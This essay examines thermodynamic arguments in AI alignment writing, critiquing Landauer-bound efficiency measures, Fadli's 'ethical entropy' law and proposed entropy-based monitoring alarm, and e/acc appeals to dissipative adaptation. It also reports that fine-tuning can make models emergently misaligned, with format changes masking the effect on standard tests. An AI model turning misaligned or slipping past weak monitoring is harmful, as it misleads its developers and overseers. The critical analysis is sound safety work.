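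Measurements made before fine-tuning may partly predict which questions will draw harmful answers afterwards. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close the original model's internal activity on a test question was to its average activity on the fine-tuning data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning; the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The study averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for a single question are probably less accurate.

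This method predicts which questions are most likely to draw misaligned answers, not whether a dataset will cause misalignment. But it gives developers a reason to test models on questions that resemble the training data. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment on the standard questions fell by about half on average. A developer who used only those questions could mistake the effect of a format change for an improvement in safety.

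## Thermodynamic laws in writing about AI alignment

Tests cover only a sample of a model's behavior, so a law limiting what any AI system could do or become would be very valuable. Several writers have looked for one in thermodynamics. Some apply the physics literally, to the heat that computers give off, while others borrow little more than the terms "entropy" and "second law".

### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

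In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must release when it erases information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Two possible physical states become one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The cell therefore has to release heat of at least

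kT ln 2

At room temperature, Landauer's bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested it with a one-bit memory made from a microscopic bead in a laser trap. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat released came to the bound.

Current hardware uses far more energy per operation than the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) assume that processors carry out 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule during training. At that rate, each operation uses about 1.4 billion times that minimum. If an operation had to erase 100 bits, it would still use about 14 million times the minimum for erasing them.

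Landauer's bound depends on how many bits a computer erases, not on what they mean. Gamal Eldin (2026) points out in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* that erasing a wrong token takes as much energy as erasing a correct one. The same is true of tokens in a plan to help someone and tokens in a plan to rob them. The bound may one day limit how much computing people can do, but it has no bearing on a system's goals.

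### Bits per joule

In a February 2026 paper, Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures of efficiency. The first, for learning, is the number of new bits a system stores about its environment, divided by the energy it uses. The second, for control, is the capacity of the channel from a system's actions to its later observations, also per joule. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of control.

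Landauer's bound suggests a ceiling of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, but only if all the energy used is counted. If a calculation leaves out the energy needed to blank a system's memory cells, the number of bits per joule has no limit, because a reversible circuit could copy information about the world into blank cells with as little heat as one likes. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to state which energy flows they count. They also ask how long the process took, because it can approach zero heat only by running extremely slowly.

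The worked example compares two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. On one test the larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits per token, which would save 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving was about 0.1 bits per joule of extra energy. Comparing this figure with 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule means little, because the billion tokens are an arbitrary choice. A trillion tokens would give about 100 bits per joule for the same two models.

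Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that such figures depend on conventions and are useful only for comparing systems measured under the same ones. Within those limits, the measures seem reasonable, but they do not measure alignment. The robot has 3 bits of control whether it would choose the best of the eight outcomes or the worst.

### What it takes to know something

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used thermodynamics in 2008 to argue that nobody can form accurate beliefs about the world without observing it. His essay, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, runs roughly as follows:

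1. The laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one. If one part of the system ends up with fewer possible states, another part must end up with more.
2. Entropy measures an observer's uncertainty about the exact state of a system. Someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a glass of hot water could turn its heat into useful work, like the demon that James Clerk Maxwell imagined sorting fast molecules from slow ones.
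3. Knowledge has to be stored in something physical, such as a brain, whose state then correlates with the thing known.
4. If that correlation could arise without interaction or cost, anyone could use it to get free work out of hot water, which the second law forbids.
5. Accurate beliefs therefore require both interaction and thermodynamic work.

The view of entropy in step 2 is no longer unusual. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes entropy as "less a fact about the world than a reflection of our growing ignorance". Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected to his claim that hot water becomes colder when someone learns the state of its molecules, since a thermometer would show no change. But the argument only requires that someone can use the knowledge to extract work.

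Suppose the water has four equally likely states and the demon's memory records which one it is in. The water and the memory each have 2 bits of entropy, but they have only 2 bits in total because either one determines the other. The demon can use its record to bring the water into a single state, whichever state it started in. The water's entropy drops to zero, and the demon's memory is left with 2 bits that no longer correspond to the water's state. To repeat the process, the demon has to clear its memory, which takes at least 2kT ln 2 of work.

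Step 5 therefore needs a qualification. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, argued in 1982 that a measurement can in principle be made without dissipating energy, and that the dissipation comes from erasing the memory afterward. Yudkowsky treats this as a difference of wording, which is fair as long as blank memory counts as something the measurement uses up.

The need to interact with something to learn about it limits AI as much as people. However well a system reasons, it cannot know how a coin landed if no evidence of the toss has reached it, even indirectly. The work needed to store information hardly limits either. Storing a million bits takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, which a brain running on 20 watts uses in less than a millionth of a billionth of a second.

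Yudkowsky also left logical deduction out of the argument, because a reversible computer could do it while dissipating arbitrarily little energy. An AI might therefore draw far more conclusions than a person from the same evidence, and the argument does not limit how many it draws or what it does with them.

Some measures called "thermodynamic" don't involve heat. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of valid outcomes that would otherwise be rare. If such an outcome would normally occur once in a million attempts and a system achieves it half the time, the system scores 499,999. The score is a ratio of probabilities, so it has no physical units. It also depends heavily on the researcher's choices, such as the baseline. A sensible sentence is much rarer among random letters than among random words, so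 the same writer would score higher against a baseline of random letters.

### A second law for goals

Fadli (2025) proposes a law about alignment itself in *The Second Law of Intelligence*, from November 2025. It assumes that an AI system pursues each of n possible goals with some probability pᵢ, which researchers could infer from its behaviour. The system's "ethical entropy" is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

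and it changes at the rate

dS/dt = σ − γ

Here σ is the rate at which training noise and loopholes in the reward produce entropy, and γ is "alignment work", such as training on human feedback. Since σ is never negative, S cannot fall without alignment work.

S is a Shannon entropy, so it measures how widely a system's goals are spread, not how bad they are. The table compares S with −ln p, where p is the probability of the intended goal. Unlike S, −ln p always increases as that goal becomes less likely.

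| Intended goal | Harmful goal | Third goal | S | −ln p(intended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | infinite |

Fadli says that S = 0 means perfect alignment only if the one remaining goal is the intended one, but the law and the proposed controls use only S. If a system went from an even split between goals to pursuing only the harmful one, S would fall from 1.10 to 0, which would count as an improvement.

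The claimed proof works out how S changes as stochastic gradient descent updates the weights. The result has one term that depends on how well the loss matches the true objective, and a noise term that Fadli says is always positive on average. A small example shows that the noise term can be negative on average. Suppose a system has two goals and a single weight x, the odds of one goal over the other are eˣ, and the loss does not depend on x. Only noise then moves x. At x = 0 the goals are equally likely and S is 0.69, its highest possible value, so any movement lowers it. If x reaches 3 or −3, one goal is much more likely than the other and S has fallen to 0.19, without any corrective feedback.

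In a large population of such systems, both goals would remain equally common. That may be the intuition behind the law, but Fadli defines S for a single system with its own weights.

Fadli also argues that misaligned settings of the weights vastly outnumber aligned settings, so a noisy search will drift towards misaligned ones. The same reasoning would prove that networks can't learn language, because nearly all settings of the weights produce gibberish. Training finds the rare settings that work because the gradient points towards them.

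Fadli argues that the analogy with physics is more than a metaphor because both kinds of entropy count the microscopic possibilities compatible with what we observe. But the second law also needs an isolated system, and Yudkowsky's derivation of it depends on different states never merging. Gradient descent merges them all the time, since networks that start with different weights near the same minimum end up in the same place. A network in training also isn't isolated, because every step brings in data. Stopping the training would isolate it, but then its weights would stay the same, and so would S. The computer itself does obey the second law, by giving off heat.

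### The threshold and the measurements

According to Fadli, a system stays aligned only if the alignment work exceeds

γ = (λ_max/2) ln N

where N is the number of weights and λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, reflects how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With 7 billion weights and λ_max = 1.2, the threshold is 13.6.

The threshold's value depends on how the weights are stored. If an engineer stores every weight as a number twice as large and has the program halve it before use, the network behaves exactly as before. But changing a stored number now has half the effect, so λ_max falls to a quarter of its value and the threshold drops to 3.4. The threshold also doesn't fit the law it comes from. Under that law, S stops rising when γ equals σ, and Fadli's formula for σ includes the learning rate and the amount of noise, neither of which appears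 in the threshold.

To test the theory, Fadli simulated "a 7B-parameter model" by solving the equation for S numerically with N set to 7 billion. The simulation used no language model. In 20 runs without alignment work, S rose from 0.32 to an average of 1.69. In 20 runs with γ = 20.4, it fell to zero. The equation subtracts γ from the growth of S, so a large enough γ was bound to stop that growth. Fadli calls the simulation a simplified abstraction, admits that the ln N term needs a more rigorous justification, and asks for measurements on real models.

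Fadli published such measurements a month later, in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*. A classifier sorted responses into five types: aligned help, misaligned help, justified refusals, unjustified refusals and irrelevant answers. Entropy calculated from its labels agreed well with entropy calculated from human labels. With 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, the average S was 0.70 nats for less-aligned models and 0.12 for models tuned to follow instructions. Fadli had no access to an untuned model for two of the four model families and used an older released model for each instead.

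This is a real difference in behaviour and much better evidence than the simulation. But S now describes types of response rather than goals, and the models' weights do not change between responses. A model that gives aligned help to a prompt half the time and a justified refusal the other half scores 0.69, about the same as the less-aligned models, while a model that always gives harmful help scores 0.

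The reported drift is also hard to believe. Fadli gives a rate of about 0.013 nats per step for less-aligned models over 1,000 simulated interactions, and assumes it is constant. The entropy of five types can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats. At that rate, S would rise from zero to this maximum in 124 steps. In the paper's own example of a conversational system, S rose from 0.32 to 0.68 over 500 interactions, or about 0.0007 per interaction.

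Fadli infers from the drift that tuning supplies 0.012 to 0.013 nats of alignment work per step. That is about a thousandth of the 13.6 nats in the first paper, where a step was a weight update rather than an interaction with a user. The two figures do not seem to measure the same quantity.

Fadli suggests monitoring deployed models with an alarm that goes off whenever S changes by more than 0.001 between samples of 50 responses. If all 50 responses are of one type and one changes, S rises by 0.10, so the alarm would go off almost constantly. Tracking the share of misaligned responses, which the classifier already provides, would be simpler.

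Fadli may still be right that alignment needs upkeep. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, a round of training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned. But that effect depends on the training data, and researchers can study it without an analogue of the second law of thermodynamics.

### Dissipation as a reason to speed up

Fadli concludes from the second law that people must control AI continuously. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Its founders use similar physics to argue against such control. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They rely on physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which concerns matter that absorbs work from outside and releases it as heat.

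In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) consider particles in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature while an outside force does work on them. They start from a known result: a process that releases heat Q is exp(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reversal. With a heat of 10kT, that is a factor of about 22,000. To compare two different outcomes, A and B, they derive

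ln(P_A/P_B) = Δln Ω + Δln R + Δ⟨Q⟩/kT − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of arrangements that make up the outcome, R is the probability of returning to the start, ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, and Φ is a correction for fluctuations in that heat. If the other terms are equal, the outcome that releases more heat is more likely.

The other terms are usually not equal, because releasing heat is what makes a process hard to reverse. If A releases 10kT more heat than B, but the logarithm of its chance of going back is lower by 12, then B is about seven times as likely as A. Perunov and colleagues themselves give two reasons to doubt that such a formula could be useful. Calculating R requires knowing the rates of all possible transitions, and the exact average over heat depends mostly on paths too rare to observe. They reduce the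 second problem by considering only likely paths.

*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", partly because a path that is more likely than its reverse isn't necessarily more likely than a different path. Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, still call it a hypothesis and study it in a particle with two resting positions. They describe an earlier quantum model in which the probability of a transition rose in proportion to the work absorbed, not exponentially.

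Jezos and bayeslord go much further. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They apply this claim to life and intelligence, then to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms". They also describe capitalism as a form of intelligence.

A forum post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts England's derivation but rejects this extension. As far as we know, no outside force does work on the universe as a whole, so it does not meet the theory's conditions. The Earth does, but it turns sunlight into heat whether the light falls on forest or bare rock, and Mercury, which receives about as much sunlight in total, does the same without life. On the largest scales, black holes contain far more entropy than living things could produce, so a civilization that wanted to maximize entropy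 should throw its planets into one. A commenter replied that the theory might still explain how structure arises in smaller, well-chosen systems. That is plausible, but it would not predict the future of a civilization.

Nobody has said how to measure the formula's terms for societies, such as the probability that a company will retrace its history. Jezos and bayeslord also argue that competition and variety help societies adapt, citing a theorem from genetics. That may be a good argument for markets, but economists can test it without thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord add that there is no need to worry about highly intelligent machines that lack consciousness, because these would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage", but England's formula does not refer to consciousness.

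The last step of the argument goes from what happens to what ought to happen, when *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* recommends following the "will of the universe". But even if physics did make civilizations that use a lot of energy more likely, this would not make them good. Physics also makes houses lose heat in winter, and people insulate their walls to slow the loss. And if the trend were inevitable, it would not need a movement to speed it up.

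Some supporters reply that cultures with other values will eventually die out, leaving the values that spread best. That prediction gives nobody a reason to adopt those values now. If machines replaced humanity and used more energy than we do, that would count as progress if dissipation were the measure. Jezos and bayeslord might accept that, since they say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But England's equations are no reason for people who care whether humanity survives to stop caring.
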